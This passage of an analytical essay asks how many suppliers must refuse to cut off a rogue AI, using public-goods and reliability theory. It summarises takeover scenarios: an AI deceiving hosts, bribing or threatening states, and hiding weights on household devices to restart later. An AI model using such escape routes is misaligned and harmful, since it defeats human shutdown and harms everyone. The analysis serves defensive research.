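# Cutting Off a Rogue AI: How Many Suppliers Must Refuse and How Few Can Undo It

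## The claim that one willing supplier is enough

A rogue AI is an AI system that operates outside anyone's control, including its developer's. It would still need chips, a place to host them, a network connection and electricity, and at present people make, own or maintain all of these. An *input* is anything the AI cannot run without, and a *supplier* is any party able to provide one, such as a cloud company, a government or a person with a few graphics cards at home. It therefore seems that people could stop a rogue AI by withholding inputs. A common objection is that nearly every supplier would have to refuse, because the AI would need only one willing supplier.

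The reassurance is often put as a question, such as "why can't we just unplug it?" in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper on the duty of states to regulate AI. The thought is that an AI is only a machine. A fuller argument is that computers need a lot of human work to keep running. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, made this argument in an essay answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who wrote in 2022 that losing to a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. The essay argues that an AI that did this would probably doom itself. Power stations need crews and spare parts, which people make. GPUs, the chips that run most AI, last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with a few key firms at each step and much of the know-how in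 engineers' heads. An AI might work all this out for itself, but it could not be sure without practice, and people would notice it practising chip manufacture far sooner than they would notice a concealed goal.

AI Impacts also considers an AI that keeps the skilled people alive and persuades or enslaves them. That could work if the AI got "all of the relevant humans to cooperate", but there are many of them, all over the world, so this looks much harder than winning over a chosen few.

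This argument is about extermination, so it supports less reassurance than people draw from it. It gives good reason to think that a rogue AI would need living suppliers for some time, but it doesn't show that those suppliers would refuse to serve it. An AI that pays its electricity bill is consistent with everything in the essay. One commenter wrote that the essay misses obvious partial workarounds because it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's position.

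In the 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky grants that dependence on servers would make things harder for AIs trying to take over, but thinks that "a relatively modest amount of property safe from shutdown" could house a huge population of them as they earned money, recruited people and developed weapons. Karnofsky describes several ways they could get such property. Human allies, won over by deception, threats or promises of good treatment later, could rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would see only human property. Karnofsky notes in a footnote that nobody has to turn up in person to rent server time from Amazon. AIs already working inside a company could exploit holes in its security and use its servers for themselves while faking signs of honest work. AIs might also make a deal with a government. Karnofsky offers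 these routes as speculative illustrations and puts little weight on any one of them.

How much property is needed depends on how many copies of the AI are running. Karnofsky borrows figures from a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that a human-level system takes about 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The operations needed to train one system could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million copies for a year. An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at about 10^15 operations a second, so it could run ten copies if there were no losses. A thousand copies would need a hundred chips, which a small hosting firm or a rich individual could own. Three hundred million copies would need 30 million chips, far more than a modest amount of property. Faster chips and more efficient software would reduce both numbers, though Karnofsky already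 assumes that running a copy takes only a tenth of the computing power in the forecast's central estimate. So the reply is strong for a small population of AIs and much weaker for the enormous one that makes the scenario frightening.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky thanks for discussing the essay, put the one-supplier argument most directly in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Shulman imagines an escaped AI that already controls some servers. It approaches countries that are behind in the AI race, such as North Korea, and offers them advanced technology in return for server farms and workers to build robots. Each country knows that if it declines, another may accept, which gives it a reason to accept first. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, could not think what government would be stupid enough to agree, but then suggested that the AI could get around this by pretending to be a criminal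 gang that the big cloud companies would not serve.

### The argument as four premises

A *refusal coalition* is the group of suppliers that withhold an input from the AI. A *defector* is a supplier that keeps serving the AI, whatever its reasons and whether or not it ever promised to refuse. The AI's *need* is the amount of an input it must have for a stated purpose.

1. A rogue AI needs certain inputs, and other parties supply them.
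2. One supplier of each input can cover the AI's need.
3. The suppliers are too many for all of them to refuse.
4. A defector's service lasts long enough to matter.

If all four are true, a refusal coalition can include every supplier but one of each input and still fail.

Both sides accept that a rogue AI would, for now, depend on others. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five things that authorities could cut off: data centres, networks, robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. Counts of today's suppliers show who controls each of them. The dependence may not last. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AIs could maintain and expand themselves without human help within ten years. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of that at less than 10% within twenty years.

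Whether one supplier is enough depends on how much the AI needs and how much that supplier can provide. Calculation can help answer this, as can the economic theory of public goods, which classifies the rules that turn individual contributions into a total. The claim also requires a willing supplier of each input. The AI needs chips, hosting and power all at once, so its opponents can choose which input to fight over, and they need every supplier of only that input to refuse. This partly reconciles AI Impacts with Karnofsky. The AI has to win over every firm in chipmaking, where a few firms each do work that hardly anyone else can do, while the coalition has to hold every firm in hosting, where a great many sell much the same thing.

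How fast a refusal works also depends on the input. If every chipmaker refused tomorrow, the AI could run for years on chips already installed. Cutting power to a site works at once, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that it stops only the machines there. The forum post *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* recommends electricity as an extra layer of control over AI, but concedes that off-grid generation and scattered computing would weaken it.

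Evidence on whether all the suppliers of an input could refuse together comes from supplier counts, legal analysis, and experiments by psychologists and economists in which one low contributor spoils the result for the whole group. According to *The Law of Stop*, current legal instruments divide the power to interrupt an AI among several actors without creating any structure through which they could act together, and none of those instruments covers the computing hardware itself. How far the AI has spread also matters. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats shutdown as fairly straightforward for an AI that runs only in data centres, but leaves open whether it is technically feasible for one that has spread widely across personal computers.

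The last question is how long a supplier keeps serving the AI, which the phrase "one supplier is enough" leaves out. A host that discovers after two days that its customer is a rogue AI counts as a defector only for those two days. The AI must then find another host, and another after that, so it may need a steady run of defectors. Past cases in which companies cut off a customer show how long the customer stayed offline and who took it on next. The AI incidents of 2026 show how long suppliers went without noticing what they were serving.

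### Willing, coerced and unwitting defectors

A willing defector knows what it is serving and prefers to continue. Shulman's rogue state is one example. Another is an operator that has no sympathy for the AI but has built it into its business and won't accept the losses from turning it off. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* raises this possibility on a larger scale: if an AI were embedded in power grids, communications and finance, shutting it down might do damage that no society would accept, even if nobody sympathised with the AI.

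A coerced defector supplies the AI only because it is afraid to refuse. Karnofsky mentions threats against political leaders and the chief executives of companies that run many AIs. Shulman, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, describes an AI with biological weapons that could kill most people, so that a government considering bombing the server farms would have to weigh the deaths of its own citizens. Only a very capable AI with a secure base could make such threats, so it must already have found some other kind of defector.

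An unwitting defector does not know that its customer is a rogue AI. In Karnofsky's version, the AI's operation looks from outside like some people renting a lot of servers to run trading strategies. This case weakens the reassurance most, because a host can join the coalition in good faith, promise to refuse, and still serve the AI without knowing it. It also changes how to read AI Impacts' remark about needing all of the relevant humans. The engineers who keep a power grid running already cooperate with everybody connected to it. While the human economy is intact, a hidden AI gets their labour at the ordinary price, and they could refuse only by finding out which customer it was or by cutting off innocent customers too.

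So an unwitting supplier could also be enough. But it may stop once it finds out whom it is supplying, and large orders invite questions, so this is probably the easiest kind of supplier for a rogue AI to find and the hardest to keep. Identity checks on cloud customers, which *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests, would help prevent this, but they wouldn't stop a government that had made a deal.

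### Surviving and growing

What a rogue AI needs depends mainly on whether it is trying to stay on or to grow, a distinction Cotra draws in a January 2026 post. To stay on, AIs would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the machinery they run on. To grow, once they had gained what they could from better software, they would need mined quartz, wafers, finished chips, new buildings and new power stations. Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes between global and local operation. An advanced AI needs all five of the listed dependencies to function at global scale, but some of them alone could sustain it locally.

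For this reason Gruetzemacher accepts that an AI may survive the containment phase of an emergency, provided that it cannot operate freely. The risk is that it returns afterwards. It might split its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) among thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model when the authorities relax. The owners of those devices would be unwitting defectors, each supplying only a little storage, and a few of them would be enough to defeat a strict aim such as erasing every copy.

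Growth takes far more people. Cotra guessed that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of humans, and Lee did not disagree. Lee thought that even if robots did most of the physical work, thousands of people would not be enough to do the rest, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra worries that if the number of people needed does fall to thousands or hundreds, a few who defect or give in to threats could keep the whole thing going.

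Whether one willing supplier is enough depends on which supplier it is and what the AI is trying to do. Suppose three hosts rent out servers. Alder has 100, Birch has 40 and Cedar has 10. A rogue AI needs 8 servers to keep running and 60 to train a more capable successor. Alder and Birch refuse to supply it, but Cedar mistakes it for a trading firm and accepts. The AI can keep running, because shutting it down would have required all three to refuse. But it cannot train the successor. Even if Birch also supplied it, the AI would have only 50 servers, so Alder can prevent the training alone. If only Alder supplied the AI, it would have enough servers for both purposes. If all three hosts buy electricity from the same utility, the utility can stop the AI without their help, but doing so would also black out everyone else on the line.

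Karnofsky would answer that Cedar is only the beginning, because an AI on ten servers can earn money, rent more servers and expand its headquarters. The larger claim depends on this growth, which is harder than survival because someone has to be willing to take the AI's money. With Alder refusing, the AI in the example can rent everything Birch and Cedar have and still be ten servers short, however much it earns. In a bigger market it would find other sellers, but each would be another defector and another chance of discovery. A government sponsor could spare it much of that search by building the server farms itself, though the sponsor would still have to get the chips from someone.

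## Public-goods theory: when the smallest contribution decides

If a refusal coalition cut off a rogue AI, everyone would be safer, including people who did nothing to help. Economists call a benefit like this a public good: nobody can keep others from enjoying it, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. The amount a group gets depends on what its members contribute and on the *aggregation rule* that combines their contributions. Economists traditionally assumed that the rule was addition. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that it often isn't and analyzed two other rules.

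Write x_i for the contribution of member i and X for the total amount of the good.

- **Sum:** X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Cuts in greenhouse gases work this way, since a tonne counts the same whoever cuts it.
- **Weakest-link:** X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). The smallest contribution is the total.
- **Best-shot:** X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). If several laboratories look for a cure, the most successful one finds it for everybody.

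Hirshleifer illustrated weakest-link goods with Anarchia, a low-lying island where each islander builds a dyke along his own piece of shore. When the sea rises above the lowest stretch of dyke, it floods the whole island, so anyone who has built higher than that has wasted the extra work. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* describes the example in order to criticise it.

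A rogue AI looking for a host faces the same arithmetic from the other side. Suppose that any one host could cover its need, and let s_i be the share of that need, from 0 to 1, that host i is prepared to serve. If the AI uses the best host it can find, it gets max(s₁, …, sₙ). Host i's refusal is x_i = 1 − s_i, and the coalition achieves whatever part of the need goes unmet:

1 − max(s₁, …, sₙ) = min(1 − s₁, …, 1 − sₙ) = min(x₁, …, xₙ)

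So refusal is a weakest-link good for people because supply is a best-shot good for the AI. If nineteen hosts refuse completely and the twentieth serves in full, the coalition has achieved nothing. This equivalence holds only if the AI draws on one host at a time, and a different rule applies if it can collect a little from each of several hosts.

### Why free riding is weaker here

To see what suppliers would do under the weakest-link rule, take a contribution that comes in degrees, such as how strictly a host checks its customers. A hidden AI will rent from the laxest host, so everyone's protection is min(x). Let each unit of strictness cost a host b, in staff time and lost customers, and let each unit of protection be worth a to every host, with a greater than b. A host's payoff is then

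a·min(x) − b·x_i

Each host does best to match m, the lowest level among the other hosts. A host that is stricter than m loses b on each extra unit and gets nothing in return. A host that is laxer than m is the weakest link, so each unit it adds, up to m, raises everyone's protection by one unit and leaves it better off by a − b. Any common level is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no host can gain by changing its own choice alone, and no unequal set of levels is one. At a common level x every host gets (a − b)x, so they all prefer the highest possible level.

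With a = 3 and b = 1, if every host is at level 10, each gets 20. A host that drops to 9 alone gets 18, and one that rises to 11 alone gets 19, so none gains by moving. The same is true at level 0, where a host that moves to 1 alone gets −1 instead of 0. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove a more general version in which each member has its own preferred level, the one it would choose if its contribution alone determined the total. The equilibria are exactly the common levels from zero up to the lowest of these preferred levels.

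Members of a group producing a weakest-link good have little temptation to shirk if the others contribute, although people who borrow the label usually mean that the group is bound to fail because somebody will shirk. Compare two groups of ten in which full cooperation is equally beneficial. The first produces a sum good, and each unit costs its contributor 1 and gives every member 0.3. If all ten contribute a unit, each receives 3 at a cost of 1. A member who holds back saves 1 and loses only 0.3, so everyone holds back. The second group produces a weakest-link good with a = 3 and b = 1. Full cooperation again gives each member 3 at a cost of 1, but a member who holds back now saves 1 and loses 3, because every member is pivotal and nobody can free-ride on the others' contributions.

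The economist Hal Varian finds the same contrast in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which models people maintaining a computer system. When reliability depends on total effort, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, everyone else free rides, and the system is less reliable than would be best for the group. When it depends on the smallest effort and the members are all alike, the best equilibrium is what a planner acting for the whole group would choose, however many members there are. Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

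This rules out one version of the one-supplier argument, that some host will always free ride on the others' refusal. A host that knowingly keeps serving the AI gets no protection from the others' refusal, because its own service defeats the cutoff. It must either value the revenue more than the cutoff or think the cutoff will fail anyway.

### Confidence in the other suppliers

Hirshleifer expected groups to end up at the best equilibrium, and Varian gives one reason to agree. If members act in turn and can see what earlier members did, the first member knows the rest will match its contribution as long as it isn't more than they want to give. The first member then has no reason to start low, so the best equilibrium is the only outcome left. Hosts facing a rogue AI would seldom be in this position, because they would have to decide at about the same time and can't easily see how carefully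 a competitor checks its customers.

Cornes and Hartley also doubt Hirshleifer's expectation, noting that experiments have not supported it. They add a theoretical reason, based on a family of rules that gradually approach the pure minimum. Each rule has exactly one equilibrium, and as the rules get closer to the minimum, that equilibrium typically settles below the best one possible under the minimum itself. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes players' behavior in some of the best-known experiments to strategic uncertainty, meaning each player's doubt about what the others will do.

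A simple model shows how much doubt a coalition can stand. Each of n suppliers either refuses or serves. Refusing costs a supplier c in lost revenue, whatever the others do. A successful cutoff is worth v to it. It believes that each other supplier will refuse with probability q, independently of the rest. If it serves, the cutoff fails. If it refuses, the cutoff succeeds only when all n − 1 others refuse too, which has probability q^(n−1). So it refuses only if

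q^(n−1)·v > c, or equivalently q > (c/v)^(1/(n−1))

Brooks reproduces a textbook game that can be used to check the formula. Two players each gain 2 if both contribute, and each gives up 1 by contributing. In the mixed equilibrium, each contributes with probability 0.5, which is also what the formula gives.

With c = 5, each supplier needs at least this much confidence in every other one:

| Suppliers | Cutoff worth 100 | Cutoff worth 10,000 |
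|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

In the middle column, success is worth twenty times what a supplier loses by refusing. A small group then needs hardly any trust, but a group of a hundred needs a great deal. In the right-hand column, the stakes are a hundred times larger, yet surprisingly this barely helps the large group. Even when everyone's survival is at issue, a supplier that thinks its refusal will be wasted has little reason to refuse, however much it wants the cutoff to work.

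At these thresholds, refusing becomes worth the risk even though the cutoff is still unlikely to succeed. A supplier with confidence 0.97 that each of the 99 others will refuse gives the cutoff about one chance in twenty. If every supplier is slightly more confident than that, they all refuse and the cutoff works, even though each expected it to fail. They all serve if each is slightly less confident, although every one of them would have preferred the cutoff.

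The weakest assumption here is that suppliers decide independently. If they would all obey a single court order and all serve the AI without one, a supplier has reason to refuse as long as it believes the order has more than a 5% chance of being issued and obeyed, whether there are three suppliers or a hundred. *The Law of Stop* found no structure for joint action. That gap is more serious than a delay, because without a shared signal each supplier must again guess what every other will do.

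Unwitting defectors limit q however loyal the hosts are. If every host wants to refuse but fails to recognise a disguised AI 2% of the time, q is at most 0.98. With a hundred hosts, that leaves each one a 14% chance that all the others refuse, which is enough to make refusing worthwhile. With two hundred, the chance is less than 2%, and no host would give up 5 for that chance of gaining 100. So a coalition can collapse because its members reasonably doubt one another's ability to recognise the AI. Better identity checks would catch the AI more often and give honest hosts a reason to refuse.

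Uncertainty about how much the AI needs may do similar damage. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports an experiment in which uncertainty about how much was required particularly hurt weakest-link groups, because nobody could make up for a low contributor.

### The supplier with the least to gain

The suppliers so far have all been alike. When they differ, Varian shows, the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the outcome for the whole group. Suppose twenty suppliers would each lose 5 by refusing. Nineteen of them value a cutoff at 100, and one values it at 4. That one will serve the AI even if it is certain that everyone else will refuse, because 4 is less than 5. If the other nineteen know this, they will serve too, because refusing would lose them 5 without achieving a cutoff. A shortfall of 1 at a single supplier thus deprives the other nineteen of a gain of 95 each, or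 1,805 in total.

In Varian's model, adding members identical to the existing ones does no harm. But if costs vary, a larger group is likely to include a member with higher costs, so reliability falls as the group grows when the smallest contribution decides. Under the sum rule, reliability rises with group size because the member with the lowest costs does the work, and a larger group is likely to include someone whose costs are lower still.

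A supplier might value a cutoff at so little because it doesn't believe in the danger, or because it thinks it can protect itself. Brooks makes the second point against Hirshleifer's island, where nothing stops a nervous islander from building a dyke around his own land. Brooks's island is a square with two owners. Each owner's shore is as long as two sides of the square, and to enclose his half completely he must also build an inner wall as long as a third side. That costs more, but his safety no longer depends on his neighbour. Brooks concludes that the island is a poor example of a weakest-link good. On this account, one benefit of agreement is saving the cost of the inner wall, since the two owners need four side lengths of dyke if they cooperate and five if one of them encloses himself.

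The objection is weaker against refusal than against dykes, because an AI that one country hosts could harm people in countries that refused it. Still, a state has something like a private dyke if it can isolate its networks or has won the AI's goodwill. Such a state gains less from a general refusal, so it is the member most likely to undermine it.

A bribe increases what a supplier loses by refusing, and the less suppliers trust each other to refuse, the smaller the bribe needs to be. Suppose a supplier has v = 100 and c = 5. If it is certain that all the others will refuse, the AI must offer it more than 95. If it is only 90% confident in each of nineteen others, refusing is worth about 13.5 before its cost of 5, so an offer of 9 is enough. The AI might not even have to pay, because a large public offer would lower every supplier's confidence in the others before anyone accepted it.

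Varian also considers a simpler contest between one attacker and one defender, where the outcome depends on the difference in their efforts. If effort is less of a burden for the defender, relative to what it stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If effort is less of a burden for the attacker, relative to its own gain, the defender has to do all it can and the attacker keeps attacking. An AI that needs only one more host to run could gain a great deal from a small bribe, so a coalition should probably expect the second situation.

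### Paying the weakest member

In the example of twenty suppliers, the reluctant one needs a payment of just over 1 to change its mind, and each of the others would gain 95. Vicary studied such transfers in 1990 and later with the economist Todd Sandler. According to Caparrós and Finus in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, this research found that if members' preferences differ enough, a payment to the weakest can raise the level of the good and leave everybody better off, including those who pay. The payment works even better if the recipient can contribute more cheaply than the donor. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, reach a similar result for groups whose members don't know one another's costs. In these groups, lowering even one member's likely costs benefits every member.

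Members can also give help in kind, as when one islander builds part of another's dyke. Caparrós and Finus leave this out of their model because it in effect turns a weakest-link good into a sum good. For refusal, the equivalent would be for somebody else to refuse in the reluctant host's place, by buying the host's servers or having the utility cut the host's power.

Paying the reluctant supplier brings back the free riding that the weakest-link rule had removed. The fund is itself a sum good, so each of the nineteen would like the others to fill it. This hardly matters while the gap is 1, since any one of them would willingly pay the whole amount. But if the AI offers the reluctant supplier 500, at least six of the others must give up their gains to outbid it, and each can hope to be one of the thirteen who don't. Paying for reluctance also gives other suppliers a reason to fake it. Arce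 and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, mention such misrepresentation as a problem that arises when members differ, and avoid it by assuming that members are identical.

Caparrós and Finus ask which agreements would last. In their model, each party first decides whether to join. The members then choose the level that is best for them jointly, and each outsider does what is best for itself. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. If the parties are all alike, an agreement changes nothing, because they would have chosen the same level without it. Caparrós and Finus assume here that the group finds the best equilibrium, which doubt can prevent. If the parties differ and no money changes hands, any agreement that raises the level is unstable, because it has to include the party that wants the lowest level, and that party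 does better by leaving. With payments between parties, at least one stable agreement that raises the level always exists, but it need not include everyone.

Two groups of three suppliers show what this depends on. A supplier whose preferred level is p gets a payoff of pQ − Q²/2 when all three are at level Q. In both groups, the preferred levels add up to 12, and an agreement among all three would set Q at 4.

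| Preferred levels | Level without agreement | Total gain from agreement | What weak members would gain by leaving | What strong members would lose by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2, 5, 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1.25 |

The last two columns add up the results of each member leaving alone. In the first group, the strong member would lose 2.5 by leaving, so it can pay the two weak members the 1 they need to stay. In the second group, the weak member needs 2, but the strong members would give up only 1.25 between them to keep the agreement, because either could leave and still benefit from any deal the other makes with the weak member. So the agreement worth 6 fails and the one worth 1.5 holds. Caparrós and Finus prove this pattern for a broad class of cases and call it a paradox, since the differences that make agreements stable also make them worth little. Their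 ideal group has many members who want slightly less than the agreed level and one who wants far more and pays the rest. A rich government compensating many mildly reluctant hosts would come close to that. A coalition of keen states facing one that hardly cares resembles the second group.

Varian also considers penalties. Under strict liability, a member has to compensate the others for a failure however careful it was. Because the others are compensated, they no longer mind a failure and stop making an effort. This can be harmless under the sum rule, where only one member needs to work anyway, but under the weakest-link rule the system fails without everyone's effort. A negligence rule works better. A court sets a standard of care, and only a member who falls short of it has to pay for the damage. The standard also gives everyone the same equilibrium to aim for, out of the many possible.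 For hosts, it might be a required level of identity checking. It would not bind hosts outside the court's jurisdiction, where an AI would presumably look.

### Partial refusal

How well the pure weakest-link rule fits depends on what suppliers withhold. It fits identity checks fairly well, because the AI can go to whichever host is laxest, but it fits amounts of computing power badly. In the earlier example, the hosts Alder, Birch and Cedar have 100, 40 and 10 servers, and the AI needs 8 servers to keep running and 60 to train a successor. If Alder lets 5 servers slip through, Birch lets 3 through, and Cedar refuses completely, the smallest refusal is Birch's, at 92.5%. The pure rule counts this as close to a complete cutoff, but the AI has its 8 servers and runs normally. In the original case, only Cedar serves the AI, so the smallest refusal is zero. The pure rule counts this as total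 failure, but the AI has only a sixth of the servers it needs for training. The rule overstates the cutoff in the first case and understates it in the second because the AI's computing power depends on the total it gets from all hosts.

Economists have proposed several rules that lie between the sum and the minimum. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), which corrects a diagram in the original paper, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. The total is the ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and the minimum if the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, two full refusals and one full defection give 0.75 out of a possible 1.75, where the minimum would give 0.

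The economist Richard Cornes proposed a "weaker-link" rule in 1993. *Introductions of Invasive Species* (Burnett 2006) explains that under this rule, contributions above the lowest one still bring benefits, but smaller ones the further they exceed it. Versions of the rule differ on the case that matters most here, in which one member contributes nothing. One form of the version that Cornes and Hartley analyse is the harmonic mean, which is the number of members divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their contributions. Refusals of 1, 1 and ½ then give 0.75, so the strict members partly make up for the lax one. Refusals of 1, 1 and 0 give zero, as they would if only the lowest contribution counted. In the version that Arce and Sandler use, a single contributor can achieve something even when the other does nothing. The harmonic mean is closer to the problem of switching an AI off, while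 Arce and Sandler's version is closer to the problem of keeping it small.

None of these rules depends on who defects. In Hirshleifer's weighted version, a full defection by Alder does as much damage as one by Cedar, because only the ranking of the contributions counts. But Alder has ten times as many servers as Cedar and could supply the whole training run alone, so any rule for growth has to weight suppliers by capacity.

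Partial success also makes suppliers less willing to refuse. Arce and Sandler describe a game in which two countries can each contribute up to two units, and each unit lowers the contributor's own payoff by 2. The first unit adds 3 to each country's payoff. A matching unit from the other country would add only 1 more to each, which is less than the 2 it would lose by contributing, so it stays out. In the only stable outcomes, one country contributes a single unit for a net gain of 1, and the other contributes nothing and gains 3. If both contributed two units, each would have a net gain of 4, but either could then do better by cutting back. In a second game, where benefits fall off less steeply, full contributions by both are stable, although several worse outcomes are also stable.

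The more a partial refusal achieves, then, the easier it is for each supplier to leave refusing to the others. Alder's refusal alone prevents the training, so Birch can rent the AI all 40 servers, keep the revenue and be just as safe from the successor as if it had refused too.

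## Calculation: how many defectors make refusal useless

A rule that weights suppliers by capacity is easiest to write for a single input. Let a_i be the amount of that input that supplier i can provide, and let b be the AI's need. Set d_i to 1 if supplier i defects and to 0 if it refuses. The AI gets enough when

a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ ≥ b

Refusal therefore fails once the defectors' combined capacity reaches what the AI needs. Huseby and Dahl (2022), in *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications*, call any system that follows this formula a threshold system. They write about reliability theory, the branch of engineering that uses the condition of a machine's parts to work out whether the machine will run. Here the machine is the AI's supply, and a part works when a supplier defects, so high reliability is bad for the people trying to cut the AI off.

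Imagine a market of 200 hosts with 5,000 accelerators each (GPUs and similar chips), a million in all.

| AI's need, in accelerators | Defectors that are enough to meet it | Refusals that are enough to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 199 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 1 |

The two right-hand columns always add up to 201, because if k defectors are enough, the coalition can tolerate only k − 1 and needs every other host to refuse. The one-supplier argument holds in the top row, where one defector is enough, but fails in the bottom row, where the AI must win over every host and any one of them can stop it.

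The percentage of the market that refuses is informative only when the AI needs a large part of that market. If 199 hosts refuse, 99.5% of the industry has cut the AI off, but the last host still has 625 times the 8 accelerators that the AI needs. The outcome depends on the amount left over, which is (1 − s)C if a share s of a market of size C refuses. To get that amount below 8, the coalition would need more than 99.9992% of this market. If the market becomes ten times larger and the same 99.5% refuses, the AI has 50,000 accelerators to draw on instead of 5,000.

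Hosts can also supply the AI without meaning to. If every host unknowingly lets the AI use 1% of its machines, the AI gets 10,000 accelerators, as many as it would get from two hosts defecting outright.

When hosts differ in size, which ones matter depends on how many servers the AI needs. If Alder has 100 servers, Birch 40 and Cedar 10, Alder alone decides whether the AI can get 60. Huseby and Dahl would call Birch and Cedar irrelevant, meaning that neither host's choice ever changes the outcome. If the AI needs only 45, Birch and Cedar together could replace Alder, so the refusing coalition must include Alder and one of the other two. Cedar is then as useful a second member as Birch, despite being smaller.

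The formula assumes that the AI can pool machines from different hosts. This is reasonable for an AI that wants to run more copies of a model, because separate copies can run anywhere. Training one large model across distant sites is harder, because the machines have to exchange data constantly. No single host in the invented market could supply 10,000 accelerators, so an AI that had to train in one place could not do a run of that size, even with a second defector.

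### Several inputs at once

The AI has to pass this test for every input. Suppose three firms sell chips and any one of them could supply all the chips the AI needs. The AI then needs at least one defector among the three chip sellers and at least one among the 200 hosts. People can cut the AI off if either all three chip sellers or all 200 hosts refuse.

In reliability theory, a *path set* is a set of parts that keeps a system working if all of them work, and a *cut set* is a set of parts that stops the system if all of them fail (Rausand, *Structure Analysis*). For a rogue AI, a path set is a set of suppliers whose joint service is enough to keep it running, and a cut set is a set whose joint refusal is enough to stop it. Either kind of set is minimal if removing any member would make it insufficient.

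We can draw the suppliers as branches of a wire. The wire first splits into two branches, one for each chip seller, Flint and Garnet. These rejoin, and the wire then splits into three, one for each host, Alder, Birch and Cedar. A supplier that refuses leaves a gap in its branch, and one that defects closes the gap. The AI runs if current can get from one end of the wire to the other. If the AI needs 8 servers, any one host is enough, so there are six minimal path sets, each consisting of one chip seller and one host. There are only two minimal cut sets, one made up of both chip sellers and the other of all three hosts.

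If Flint and Garnet refuse, the AI stops, even though all three hosts are willing to serve it. If Flint, Alder and Birch refuse, it keeps running on Garnet's chips in Cedar's building, so three refusals here achieve less than two. The best-shot rule applies within each input, where the AI uses the best supplier it can find, and the weakest-link rule applies across inputs, where the scarcest one limits it.

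*Constructive covers of a finite set* (2020) states that in such systems every minimal cut set shares at least one member with every minimal path set. Otherwise, every supplier in a path could serve the AI while every supplier in a cut refused it, and the AI would be both running and stopped. A coalition that contains a complete cut set therefore has a member on every supply route, so the AI cannot get around it unless it gets at least one member to defect.

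Cut sets can also mix suppliers of different inputs. If Cedar is left out, Flint sells only to Alder, and Garnet sells only to Birch, the coalition can stop the AI with both sellers, both hosts, Flint and Birch, or Garnet and Alder. Once a dealer is willing to move chips from either seller to either host, Flint and Birch are no longer enough, because the dealer can carry Garnet's chips to Alder. Garnet and Alder fail for the same reason, so each of these two pairs needs the dealer as a third member. Engineers call this layout a bridge, and Rausand works through it, as do Huseby and Dahl. A ban on resale can therefore create new cut sets even if no additional chip seller or host refuses.

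A cut set made up of chip sellers works slowly, because of the chips already installed.

### Adding probability

Nobody knows in advance who will defect. Suppose that each of n suppliers defects with probability p, independently of the others. All of them refuse with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one defector is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one defector is about 87% among 200 hosts and 3% among three chip sellers. The AI needs a defector in both groups, so its chance of getting both hosting and chips is the product, about 2.6%. At least one host is very likely to defect, but this hardly matters because the chip sellers will probably all refuse.

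To hold the risk to 10% with the hosts alone, each host's probability of defecting would have to be about 1 in 1,900. With three chip sellers, a probability of 1 in 29 each would be enough. Few industries could be loyal and competent enough to meet the hosts' threshold, but a coalition of chip sellers can work even if there are fairly ordinary doubts about its members.

The Birnbaum measure, which Huseby and Dahl describe, compares the two groups more exactly. It is the probability that, given everyone else's choices, one particular supplier's choice decides the outcome. In the invented market, this is about 85% for a chip seller and about 0.4% for a host. Slightly reducing one chip seller's probability of defecting therefore lowers the overall risk about 200 times as much as the same reduction for one host.

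The 1% chance of defection has to refer to some period. If each of the three chip sellers has an independent 1% chance of defecting each year, the chance that at least one defects within ten years is 26%. A small group is therefore less of an advantage if the coalition has to hold for long.

Resale also raises the risk. If Flint, Garnet, Alder and Birch each have a 10% chance of defecting and each seller supplies only its own host, the AI has about a 2% chance of finding a complete chain. If either seller can supply either host, the chance rises to 3.6%. Huseby and Dahl prove more generally that interchangeable spare parts are at least as good as a spare machine, and usually better.

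Larger needs require more than one defecting host, and the odds fall quickly as the number required rises. On average, two of the 200 hosts defect. The chance of at least two defectors, enough for 10,000 accelerators, is about 60%. The chance of at least five, enough for 25,000, is 5%, and the chance of at least ten, enough for 50,000, is about 1 in 25,000. If hosts really did decide independently, an AI would have almost no chance of renting even a twentieth of the market, though it would almost certainly find one host.

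### When suppliers defect together

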